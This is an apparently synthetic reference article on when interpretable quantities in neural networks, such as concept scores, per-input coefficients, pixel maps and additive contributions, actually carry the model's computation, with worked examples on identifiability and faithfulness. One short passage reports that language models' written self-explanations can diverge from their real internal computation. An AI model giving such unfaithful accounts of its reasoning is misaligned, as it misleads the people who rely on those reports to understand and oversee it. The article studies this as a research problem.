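# When the Interpretable Quantities a Model Exposes Actually Carry Its Computation

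## What it means for an exposed quantity to carry a model's computation

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, most of which mean nothing to a person. Some designers build networks so that people can interpret a few of the intermediate values. These may be a coefficient for each input, an attention weight (how heavily the network draws on each part of the input), a selected passage of text, a score for a concept such as "black wings", or a written line of reasoning. We call these values exposed quantities. People tend to read an exposed quantity as the explanation of the output, but whether they are right depends on whether and how the rest of the network uses it.

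In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained bird classifiers on a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each network first predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those attributes. Suppose a network predicts "black wings" and then "crow". For the wing score to explain the species prediction, the prediction must depend on it, so that a different score could have produced a different species. The score must also measure wing color, not some other feature that crows share. And if an equally accurate network predicts "crow" from beak shape instead, the explanation is more about one training run than about crows.

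### Paths and effects

A network can predict the species from the photograph either through the wing score or directly. The bottleneck design allows only the path through the scores. It computes f(g(x)), where g turns the photograph x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a species. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a multi-task network, which predicts concepts and species side by side from the same photograph. Overwriting the wing score in a multi-task network does not change the predicted species, because no connection leads from the score to the species. Koh and colleagues also describe networks with a side channel, which predict the species from both the concepts and the photograph directly. All of these networks can print "black wings, crow", so a reader cannot tell them apart from that output alone.

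Causal inference has terms for this difference. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes three effects of changing an input from a reference value to a new one. The total effect is the change in the output when the intermediate quantity responds as it normally would. The direct effect is the change in the output when the input changes but the intermediate quantity stays at the value it had under the reference input. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the input stays at its reference value but the intermediate quantity moves to the value it would have taken under the new input.

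For example, a model might expose the quantity q = x and output y = 2q + 3x, with x starting at 0.

- Raise x to 1 and let q follow. The output rises by 5, the total effect.
- Raise x to 1 and hold q at 0. The output rises by 3, the direct effect.
- Leave x at 0 and set q to 1. The output rises by 2, the indirect effect.

So 2 of the 5 units pass through q and 3 bypass it. Someone who watched only q would miss more than half of what changes the output.

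The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the model is linear. Pearl proves that in general the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from the new input back to the old one. In a linear model, the direct effect of the reverse change has the same size as the original direct effect and the opposite sign, so subtracting it is the same as adding the original. In a nonlinear model, the sum can be far from the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only alongside aspirin. Treatment with aspirin held at its untreated level of zero does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone is useless, then aspirin without treatment does nothing either, so the indirect effect is also zero. The total effect is still a cure, because the patient takes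 aspirin when treated.

The medical case has the form y = q·x with q = x, like a model that computes a coefficient from the input and then multiplies the input by it. In such a model, the share of the effect that passes through q has no single value until someone specifies what stays fixed.

Pearl's effects are hard to measure in people, since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But anyone with access to a network's internals can run it twice on the same photograph. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) therefore treats a deterministic network as a causal model, with the layers and the output as its variables. An intervention sets one of these variables by hand, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the bird classifier, that means overwriting the "black wings" score with a low value, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output is still "crow".

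### Route, content and uniqueness

The effects above settle only whether the influence of the input goes through the exposed quantity. Two further things can go wrong even when it does. The grouping that follows is this reference's own, as is the order:

- Route: does the effect of the input on the output pass through the quantity? Failure: the classifier prints "black wings" but recognizes the crow by a separate path.
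- Content: does the quantity hold only what its label says? Failure: the "black wings" score also encodes the shape of the beak.
- Uniqueness: do the data, or the function the network computes, fix the quantity's value? Failure: two equally accurate networks credit the same crow to its wings and to its beak.

Even in the original bird data, a predicted attribute may not have the content its label suggests. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow got that label. Because the label then describes the species rather than the photograph, a network can score well on "black wings" by recognizing a crow from any cue.

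Mutual information can measure how much information a network's score carries beyond its label. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose there are four equally common species, and crows and ravens have black wings while cardinals and bluebirds do not. Identifying the species takes 2 bits, and knowing whether the wings are black provides 1 of them. Now suppose the network's score for black wings is 0.90 for every crow, 0.95 for every raven, 0.10 for every cardinal and 0.05 for every bluebird. Rounding the score always gives the correct wing label, but the unrounded score also identifies the species. The score therefore carries 2 bits of information about the species, 1 more than the label does.

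Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, state this as an exact condition. If Z is the score, C the true concept and X the input, the score holds nothing beyond its label when I(Z; X | C) = 0, which means that once C is known, Z gives no further information about X. Ordinary concept training raises I(Z; C), the information the score holds about its concept, but doesn't limit the additional information it holds about the input, usually called leakage. In the worst case, they point out, a single score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective.

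However, mutual information does not show whether the model uses a quantity to compute its output. A score can hold 2 bits of information about the species even if the output layer does not use it. Conversely, a quantity can affect the output as expected while its label is incomplete. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internal variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing this variable changes the output exactly as the model's own accounting predicts.

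Uniqueness depends on what statisticians call identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data, so that unlimited data would determine its value. In the earlier example, y = 2q + 3x, q always equals x, so the model computes 5x. The model y = 4q + x also computes 5x, so no number of input-output pairs can distinguish the two. The data determine only that the weights sum to 5. (Identifiability disregards rescalings such as doubling q while halving its weight, which change nothing of interest.) For models that compute their coefficients from the input, whether the coefficients are unique depends on a rank condition on the inputs.

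Each network nevertheless has a definite split. When we set q to 1 and keep x at 0, one model returns 2 and the other returns 4. An intervention can therefore reveal the route inside a given network even when the data could never have determined it. A second training run from another seed (the number that fixes its random choices) might produce a different split. This also happens in practice. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with indistinguishable accuracy yielded contradictory explanations for the same input.

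That intervention uses the pair x = 0, q = 1, which lies outside the support of the data (the set of values that actually occur) because q always equals x there. This does no harm with a formula on paper, but a flexible network may behave arbitrarily at a point unlike anything in its training. The answer then describes how the network extrapolates, not how it normally works. Data that included cases where q and x differ would have avoided this problem and also identified the weights.

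### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its prediction. "Black wings, therefore crow" is plausible because crows do have black wings. It would be just as plausible coming from the multi-task network, but it would not be faithful, because that network's wing score doesn't affect its prediction.

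Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show how far an explanation's plausibility can diverge from its faithfulness. The system highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People trust the better-looking highlights, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights don't reflect how it reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor improved human performance is evidence of faithfulness. They worry about settings such as a judge reading a prediction of reoffending, where a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

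Language models that explain themselves in prose are the obvious current example of models whose explanations may not match their computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this problem to training, which rewards fluent and knowledgeable text rather than accurate reports of internal computation. It also cites studies in which targeted training made such reports more faithful.

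Researchers disagree about what faithfulness requires. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a behavioral standard in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer sees an answer with and without its explanation, then guesses the model's answer to a nearby variant of the question. This standard is easy to measure and close to what many users want, but it is weaker than route. The multi-task network's wing score has no effect on the predicted species, yet it would pass because photographs with high wing scores tend to be classified as black-winged species. That correlation is enough to predict the output, but it doesn't mean that editing the score will change the output.

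The models 2q + 3x and 4q + x make the same predictions on every input in the data but compute them differently, so explanations of how they compute should also differ. A test would wrongly call a method that gives different explanations unfaithful if it assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind existing tests but don't take a position on whether it is right. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and would therefore fail a strict standard. For 2q + 3x, reporting that two fifths of the effect passes through q is more useful than a verdict of unfaithful.

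### True of the model, true of the world

Faithfulness is how accurately a quantity describes the model. A reader may care more about the model's subject matter, such as birds, patients or loans, and a quantity can be right about either the model or its subject matter while being wrong about the other.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that an input can get credit for a prediction even when the model never reads it. They used survey records of 25,535 people and a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They divided the credit for each prediction using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. A version of the rule that breaks the correlations between inputs gave body mass index no credit, while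 a version that preserves them gave it some because it varies with inputs that the model does read.

Both versions are legitimate, and Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between breaking and respecting correlations depends on the purpose. For a model of loan default, they reset applicants' highest-ranked inputs to the average. The ranking that broke correlations lowered the predicted risk far more, as expected, because only inputs the model uses can change its prediction. For biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that respected correlations recovered more of those 40. A drawback of breaking correlations is that it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that do not occur, which critics call "impossible data points".

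Intervening on a network also differs from intervening on the world. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of swelling that accompanies knee arthritis without causing it. If a network uses swelling to grade an x-ray, overwriting its swelling score will change the predicted grade, but reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis. Showing that the network uses swelling to predict the grade is therefore not evidence that swelling causes arthritis. If the data do not determine a coefficient uniquely, its value in a particular network may describe that network accurately and still give a scientist no information about the process that generated the data.

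### Why a built-in quantity has the better claim

Instead of building a quantity into a model, researchers can estimate it after training, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept off the network's internal values. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe shows only that the information is present, so even a perfectly accurate probe is compatible with a network that ignores the concept. Probes can also be less accurate than built-in concepts. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues measured a concept error of about 9% for probes on a standard network and about 3% for the concepts of a bottleneck network.

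A quantity built into a model can be read directly, which avoids estimation error. In a bottleneck network, the displayed score is the value that the next layer receives, and anyone can overwrite it and rerun the rest of the network. This is an advantage, but it doesn't establish what the score means. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) caution in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that having a separate structure for each input's contribution does not guarantee that the contributions are meaningful, since the values may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions among inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs the same tests as any explanation produced afterwards.

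Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs and describe its own language model, Steerling-8B, have tried to specify what the claim involves. They set five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantity is part of the computation that produces the output | Route |
| Coverage | The named quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported | Route |
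| Interpretation | The label accurately describes what the quantity encodes | Content |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the result of an intervention before anyone runs it | A test of route |
| Validity | Interventions stay within what training covered | Support |

Their list does not include uniqueness, but they address it by keeping the concept library and the form of the explanation the same across training runs while the learned parameters vary. The explanations from two runs therefore use the same terms, but they may still differ.

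The exact decomposition in Steerling-8B also proves little about how the model computes. The model's score for each candidate word is exactly the sum of concept contributions and a remainder. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) redraws the model as a diagram with matching code. In that code, the network subtracts the concept part from its internal state to get the remainder, then adds the concept part back before the output layer. The two steps cancel unless someone intervenes between them, so the sum would be exact for any concept part, even a random one. The size of the remainder and the change in the output when someone edits a concept are more informative. On the size of the remainder, Madsen and colleagues report that larger training runs route more of the prediction through the concepts.

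## Coefficients computed from the input, and when they are unique

A linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Each coefficient is easy to interpret because it is the change in the output per unit of that input. But one fixed set of coefficients is often too rigid. An extra square meter adds more to the price of an apartment in a city center than on the outskirts, so in a model of prices, the coefficient for floor area should vary with location.

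Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced a model for such cases in 1993. Their varying-coefficient model makes the coefficients functions of other variables, called the context:

y = b(z)·x + noise

x is the list of inputs, z is the context, and b(z) is the list of coefficients for that context. The dot means multiplying each coefficient by its input and adding the products. The noise averages zero for every combination of x and z. In the apartment example, z is the location, and x contains the floor area and a constant 1, whose coefficient is the intercept.

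*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard form of models that adapt their parameters to a context. Statisticians usually estimate b(z) by smoothing over cases with similar contexts. Neural versions train a network to compute the coefficients from z. A network that produces another model's parameters is called a hypernetwork.

### The rank condition

Whether data can determine b(z) depends on how much x varies once z is fixed. To see this, multiply both sides of the model by x and average over all cases with the same z. The noise drops out, which leaves

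E[xy | z] = E[xx′ | z] b(z)

The matrix xx′ holds the product of every pair of inputs, and E[ · | z] is the average at context z. With unlimited data, we would know both averages, so finding b(z) means solving a system of linear equations. The system has exactly one solution when E[xx′ | z] is invertible.

If the matrix is not invertible, some nonzero list v(z) satisfies E[xx′ | z] v(z) = 0. The average of (v(z)·x)² at that context is then also zero, so v(z)·x is zero in every case that occurs. The coefficients b(z) + v(z) therefore make the same predictions as b(z), and no amount of data can distinguish them.

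For the apartments, the determinant of the matrix equals the variance of floor area at a given location. Suppose every apartment on one street has 50 square meters and costs 200,000 euros. A price of 4,000 euros per square meter with no intercept fits these data, and so does an intercept of 200,000 euros with nothing per square meter.

Breunig (2019), in *Varying Random Coefficient Models*, uses a slightly stronger condition, requiring the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix to stay above some positive bound. This also excludes matrices that come arbitrarily close to being singular. The condition is common in the literature on varying coefficients, and Breunig points out that it rules out a model whose inputs are all also part of the context.

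### Coefficients that multiply their own source

Many neural versions violate the condition because they compute the coefficients from the same x that the coefficients multiply, so that y = w(x)·x. Fixing the context then also fixes the inputs, so the average E[xx′ | x] is xx′. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so its rank is one, and with two or more inputs it has no inverse. We can therefore add to w(x) any function v(x) with v(x)·x = 0 without changing any output.

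Take x = (1, 2) and y = 5. The coefficients (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−1, 3) all fit, and each could come from a network that computes the function x₁ + 2x₂ everywhere that x₁ is not zero:

| Coefficients as functions of the input | Coefficients at (1, 2) | Credit to each input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 and 4 |
| ((x₁ + 2x₂)/x₁, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 and 0 |
| (1 − x₂, 2 + x₁) | (−1, 3) | −1 and 6 |

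All three networks compute x₁ + 2x₂, so a small increase in x₁ raises the output by the same amount in each. The coefficient w₁ can differ from the slope of the output in x₁ because the coefficients also change with x₁. By the product rule, the slope is w₁ plus the sum of each coefficient's rate of change in x₁ multiplied by its input. This gives 5 − 4 = 1 for the second network and −1 + 2 = 1 for the third. Reading w₁ as the slope would wrongly predict a rise five times as large in the second network and a fall in the third.

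In each of these networks, the whole output passes through the coefficients, and overwriting one changes the output by exactly the calculated amount. Yet the coefficients may give no information about how the function depends on its inputs, because we can write the same function with all of the output attributed to either input, or with a negative share attributed to one of them.

### What training settles on

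This ambiguity would matter less if training reliably produced sensible coefficients. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, NeurIPS 2024) gives some reason to hope that it does. Its hypernetwork reads a row of a table and outputs a linear model for that row, with one coefficient per column and an offset. The paper describes the resulting explanations as a "free lunch". Across 35 classification datasets, the network's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, or of a similar network without the linear layer.

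Kadra and colleagues also checked whether the linear model for one data point works for nearby points. In a proof of concept, it correctly classified 84% of the 10 nearest neighbors from each class and 77% of the 200 nearest. A network they trained to recognize edible mushrooms ranked odor as the most important feature, and odor alone is enough for more than 98.5% accuracy. On synthetic data, their explanations scored 0.987 out of 1 for faithfulness when the true function was linear. When it was not, they scored only 0.621, while a method that estimates Shapley values after training scored 0.970. So training often finds reasonable coefficients, most reliably where an ordinary regression would also have found them.

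This design does not always recover the true slopes. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, trained it on 2,000 simulated observations with known slopes. At one data point the true slopes were 0.667 and 0.905, but the network's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009, so a reader would conclude that neither input mattered. Yet the average squared error on new data was 0.0115, close to the minimum of 0.0100 that the noise allowed.

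In this case, the network had moved the prediction into the offset. The offset is also a function of x, so the inputs can affect the output through it, bypassing their own coefficients.

Hammer and colleagues blame part of the problem on the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which Kadra and colleagues had added to encourage explanations with few nonzero coefficients. The penalty usually does single out one solution, but that solution puts all the weight on whichever input has the largest absolute value at that point, regardless of what the function does with it. For example, to produce 5 from x = (1, 2), the coefficients (1, 2) give a penalty of 3, while (0, 2.5) give only 2.5. The penalty also includes the offset, which acts as the coefficient of a constant input of 1. Wherever all the real inputs lie between −1 and 1, as standardized inputs often do, the solution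 with the smallest penalty therefore puts everything in the offset.

Zakrisson and Lindholm (2024), in *A tree-based varying coefficient model*, prevent this by keeping the intercept constant, so that the coefficients have to capture as much of the structure as possible. They acknowledge that nothing can guarantee unique coefficients when context and inputs coincide, but their method recovered the true coefficients reasonably well in a simulation. The fitting procedure probably explains this result. It starts from an ordinary regression with fixed coefficients, adds small corrections from decision trees, and stops correcting a coefficient once further trees no longer improve predictions. It therefore favors coefficients that vary little, which is sensible, but this preference doesn't come from the data.

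### When the context holds only some of the inputs

Suppose there are three inputs and the context consists of the first two:

y = b₁(x₁, x₂)x₁ + b₂(x₁, x₂)x₂ + b₃(x₁, x₂)x₃ + noise

At a fixed context, x₁ and x₂ do not vary, so their terms add up to a single number, a, and the model is a straight line in x₃ with intercept a and slope b₃. If x₃ still varies when x₁ and x₂ are fixed, the data determine a and b₃ but not b₁ and b₂ separately, which statisticians call partial identification. For example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a = 5, the values (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−1, 3) for (b₁, b₂) all fit, as before.

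With only one shared input and no offset, the split is unique wherever that input is not zero, because *a* has only one term. If the model also has an offset that depends on the context, a change in the offset can cancel a change in the shared input's coefficient, so the split is no longer unique.

Forbidding the coefficient of each input from depending on that input isn't enough to make the coefficients unique, as Lee, Mammen and Park (2012) show. In x₂f(x₃) + x₃g(x₂), adding x₃ to f and subtracting x₂ from g moves the product x₂x₃ from the second term to the first without changing the sum. *Flexible Generalized Varying Coefficient Regression Models* therefore gives each such product its own term and requires the remaining functions to average zero and have no linear trend. With these constraints and a milder version of the rank condition, the functions are unique.

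Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, apply the same exclusion to a neural network. Their model is

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), with gⱼ(0) = 0

Each input has a fixed coefficient βⱼ, which a network gⱼ corrects for each case. In the model, the correction depends on x₋ⱼ, which is all the inputs except the j-th, although the paper's opening formula lets it depend on the whole input. In practice, a single network computes every correction. It receives the inputs with the j-th set to zero, along with a code for the position j. Xu and colleagues standardize the inputs, so zero is the mean of each.

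The design makes βⱼ unique for a given function. When all other inputs are at their means, the corrections to the j-th coefficient vanish, and the output is a straight line in xⱼ with slope βⱼ. When Xu and colleagues removed the exclusion, the coefficients mixed with the nonlinear effects and no longer had a meaning as regression coefficients. However, the exclusion also prevents the model from learning a term such as xⱼ². The model did poorly on data generated from x₁² + x₂² + x₃² until the researchers supplied the squares as extra inputs.

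The corrected coefficients, which are supposed to explain individual cases, can still be ambiguous. Take the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with both fixed coefficients equal to 1. At the input (1, 2), its value is 5. Putting the product x₁x₂ into the correction for the first input gives corrected coefficients of (3, 1) at that point, while putting it into the correction for the second gives (1, 2). Lee and colleagues prevent this exchange by giving products their own term. Xu and colleagues recovered the true corrections in a simulated example, but the form of their model does not guarantee this.

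A fixed coefficient can also be unique and still mislead. For the function x₁x₂ alone, the slope in each input is zero when the other is at its mean. NIMO can approximate this function only with fixed coefficients near zero and very large corrections, so ranking inputs by βⱼ would miss both inputs that matter. Xu and colleagues accept that slopes at the mean can hide an input's relevance in highly nonlinear functions, but argue that NIMO's separate linear part avoids the problem. It does so only if the linear part accounts for a good share of the function. In that case, keeping the coefficients fixed also improves accuracy. On synthetic data of this kind, with 50 inputs and 200 training examples, NIMO had an average squared error of 0.38, against 6.31 for the hypernetwork of Kadra and colleagues.

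### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, let the coefficient network use every input and instead add a penalty. Their model has the form f(x) = θ(x)·h(x), where θ(x) is the list of coefficients and h(x) is a short list of concepts, which can be the raw inputs or learned features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

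The constraint they want is that the model should behave like a linear one around each point, with coefficients that change slowly. If the coefficients were constant, they would equal the slopes of the output in the concepts. The penalty measures how far the model is from this:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)′J(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the list of the output's slopes with respect to each input, and J(x) is the matrix of the concepts' slopes with respect to the inputs. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times this penalty, so λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and stable coefficients.

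For raw inputs, J(x) drops out and the penalty is simply the distance between the coefficients and the gradient. A penalty of exactly zero would make the coefficients unique, because a function has only one gradient. It would also restrict the function severely. The following derivation is this reference's own, and assumes that there is no offset and that the penalty is zero along the whole ray from the origin through x:

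1. The model computes f(x) = θ(x)·x, and a zero penalty means θ(x) = ∇f(x). Together these give f(x) = ∇f(x)·x.
2. Scale the input by a positive number t and let φ(t) = f(tx). By the chain rule, φ′(t) = ∇f(tx)·x.
3. Applying the first step at the point tx gives φ(t) = t∇f(tx)·x, so φ′(t) = φ(t)/t.
4. The only solutions are multiples of t, so f(tx) = t f(x).

Mathematicians call such functions homogeneous of degree one, so doubling all the inputs must double the output. The length of a vector, √(x₁² + x₂²), satisfies this, but x₁² + x₂² does not. At (1, 2), x₁² + x₂² equals 5, but its gradient is (2, 4) and the dot product of the gradient and the inputs is 10, so no coefficients can both match the gradient and produce the right output. If a homogeneous function also has a gradient at zero, it must be an ordinary linear model with fixed coefficients, because dividing f(tx) = t f(x) by t and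 letting t shrink to zero gives f(x) = ∇f(0)·x.

An offset that depends on the input removes the restriction. For x₁² + x₂² at (1, 2), the coefficients (2, 4) and an offset of −5 give the correct output and match the gradient. Any function with a gradient has exactly one such representation. But the offset is now a bypass, and here it is as large in magnitude as the output. The coefficients correctly describe the effect of small changes to the inputs, but their contributions sum to 10, so they do not account for the prediction of 5.

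In practice, λ is finite and the penalty stays above zero, so the coefficients only approximate the gradient. Anyone interpreting them would need to know how large the remaining penalty is.

### Using neighboring points

At a single point x, the matrix xx′ has rank one, but its average over a neighborhood of different points can be invertible. Requiring the same coefficients throughout the neighborhood can therefore make them unique.

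Hammer and colleagues build this requirement into training. They consider the gradient penalty ideal in theory, but in practice they find that the gradient of a deep network can fluctuate from point to point and that computing second derivatives uses a lot of memory and time. Instead, they create new points between each training example and nearby examples. They apply the linear model generated for the original example to these points and penalize the squared difference between its output and the full network's. In the simulation where the coefficients had been close to zero, training with this penalty produced coefficients of 0.656 and 0.913, close to the true slopes of 0.667 and 0.905. The prediction error hardly changed, going from 0.0115 to 0.0118.

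They say the method guarantees faithful explanations, which is too strong a claim. The new points all lie on lines between existing examples, so they provide no information about directions in which the examples do not differ. If two inputs rise and fall together throughout a neighborhood, many pairs of coefficients still fit equally well. Correlated inputs cause the same problem in simpler models.

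*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) gets its coefficients by fitting linear models rather than having a network output them. The method uses a foundation model for tables, a network that predicts new rows from labeled examples without further training. It first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it then uses the foundation model's internal representation to find similar training rows, and fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models. Over 386 evaluations on classification datasets, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them.

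Both fits penalize the squares of the coefficients, which leaves exactly one best solution even when the rows don't vary enough to determine the coefficients. Repeating a fit with the same rows and settings will therefore give the same coefficients, but a different number of neighbors or penalty strength would give others. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions also don't show how an input influences the choice of similar rows or the coefficients fitted to them. For example, changing a patient's age changes the age term of the linear model, but may also change which patients the model is fitted to.

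### A coefficient for every pixel

The ambiguity is far greater with images, because a model may have thousands of coefficients for a single output. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) presents networks of this type called PiNets. An encoder turns the image into internal features, and a decoder turns those into a map with one coefficient per pixel. The model then multiplies the map by the image, pixel by pixel, and sums the result. The paper calls this multiplication the "second look", since the image enters the computation again.

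Lobet and Chiaromonte use pixels because they distrust the learned concepts of self-explaining networks. An ordinary network already combines learned features linearly in its last layer, with fixed coefficients. A self-explaining network with learned concepts replaces those coefficients with the output of a second network, so it has two components that nobody can interpret instead of one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried to give the concepts meaning by showing the training examples that activate each one most strongly, but they admit that this part is subjective. They also had a reason to avoid pixels, since people rarely understand an image in terms of pixels. Lobet and Chiaromonte's criticism is sound for learned concepts, because a unique coefficient is of little use if nobody knows what it multiplies, but it does not apply to self-explaining networks that use raw inputs.

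To evaluate explanations, Lobet and Chiaromonte propose four criteria, which they abbreviate as MARS. For a photograph of a cat next to a litter box that a model labels "cat", they amount to the following:

- Meaningful: the coefficients pick out the cat and ignore the litter box.
- Aligned: the model builds its prediction directly from the coefficients and readable features, by a simple operation.
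- Robust: the coefficients stay the same when the litter box is no longer in the picture.
- Sufficient: the model still predicts "cat" from the highlighted pixels alone.

Alignment concerns how a model computes its output, and PiNets have it by design. All three networks that compute x₁ + 2x₂ also have it, including the one that gives the first input negative credit. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that a model could assign random-looking scores and still be aligned and accurate.

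One of their variants did so. They generated images of squares, circles and triangles in varying shades and sizes, and trained networks to detect whether an image contained a triangle. Only the pixels of triangles are relevant to this task, so the correct explanation is known exactly. They scored each map of coefficients by multiplying the share of the triangles it highlighted by the share of everything else it left out. A map with the same value c at every pixel scores c(1 − c), which is at most 0.25.

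The decoder in the "Naive" variant was a simple fully connected layer. This variant classified images accurately, but its coefficients located the triangles at near-chance rates. Lobet and Chiaromonte explain that the encoder had in effect already detected the triangle, and the decoder only spread that answer over the pixels so that the sum was correct. The other variants used a decoder that builds up the map through local image operations, and their coefficients followed the outlines of the triangles. Both kinds of decoder satisfy the same equation and reach high accuracy, so the difference comes from which of the many possible maps each produces most easily.

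Lobet and Chiaromonte go further and claim that, with the better decoder, the network can't predict accurately unless its explanations are meaningful. Their evidence is 30 training runs for each variant on one synthetic task, which supports a strong tendency but not a necessity. Showing the network correct maps for 25 of its 800 training images brought the score close to perfect. This selects among the possible maps more directly, but someone has to know the correct maps in advance.

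They also trained a PiNet on satellite images of floods, using only the number of flooded pixels in each image as the target. Its coefficients overlapped with hand-drawn maps of the water by 26%, compared with 33% for a network of the same architecture trained on the maps themselves. They attribute the sharpness of the coefficients to the count being a more precise target than a yes-or-no label. But the flood model also had an encoder pretrained on satellite images and summed the coefficients without multiplying them by the pixels, so the experiment cannot show how much the count contributed.

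## Contributions and gates when the inputs are correlated

The coefficients in the previous section were ambiguous because each one could depend on any of the inputs. An additive model removes this freedom by giving each input a function of its own:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The value f₁(x₁) is the first input's contribution, and a plot of f₁ shows how it changes over the input's range. In a neural additive model, each function is a small network that reads only one input. The prediction is exactly the offset plus the contributions. But when the inputs depend on each other, the data may not determine how much each one contributes.

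### Contributions that trade places

Some of the freedom in choosing an additive model's functions is trivial. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out that we can add a constant to one function and subtract it from another without changing any prediction. Requiring each contribution to average to zero removes this ambiguity.

Dependence between inputs creates a more serious problem, called concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) define it in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* as occurring when functions of the individual inputs, not all zero, add up to a constant in every case in the data. We can then add any multiple of these functions to the model's own and adjust the offset without changing the predictions.

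Suppose x₂ is always the absolute value of x₁, and the target is y = x₂. These three additive models make the same predictions:

| f₁(x₁) | f₂(x₂) | Contributions at x₁ = −2, x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₂ | 0 and 2 |
| \|x₁\| | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| 3\|x₁\| | −2x₂ | 6 and −4 |

If x₁ is symmetric around zero, its correlation with x₂ is zero, so a table of correlations does not reveal the dependence between them. An ordinary linear regression on these inputs would have unique coefficients. The ambiguity arises only because the model can give f₁ the shape of an absolute value.

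Siems and colleagues trained a neural additive model on this problem. The correlation between its two contributions was 0.92, so it had split one effect between two inputs. They also fitted a forecasting model with a daily and a weekly component to a time series. When each component had 400 periodic terms, the components contained rapid oscillations that cancelled when added.

When inputs are strongly but not perfectly dependent, unlimited data would be enough to identify which ones the target depends on, but real samples often aren't. Zhang and colleagues simulated a target that depends directly on three inputs, one of which is nearly a function of a fourth. Models with the correct three inputs had a root mean squared error of 0.528, and models that used the fourth input in place of the one it nearly determines had an error of 0.539. Each figure varied by about 0.01 across five seeds.

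One way to avoid the problem is to report only the sum of the correlated inputs' contributions. Shifting some of the contribution from one input to the other does not change the sum, so the sum can be reliable even when the individual contributions are not. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) includes a simulation of two nearly equal inputs with opposite contributions. Each looks important alone, but the importance of the pair is almost zero.

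### Interactions and main effects

An additive model can't represent an input whose effect depends on another input. Adding functions of pairs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), fixes this but creates a new ambiguity, because we can split the same model into single-input and pair functions in different ways, even when the inputs are independent. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. We can write a model that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 as an AND interaction with no separate effects, or as x₁ + x₂ minus an OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. In the second form, each input has a positive effect of its own and the interaction is negative.

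Lengerich and colleagues resolve this with the functional ANOVA, a decomposition that assigns to an interaction only what functions of fewer inputs cannot explain. Without changing the model's predictions, their algorithm moves the average of each row and column of the interaction table into the corresponding main effect, repeating until every average is zero.

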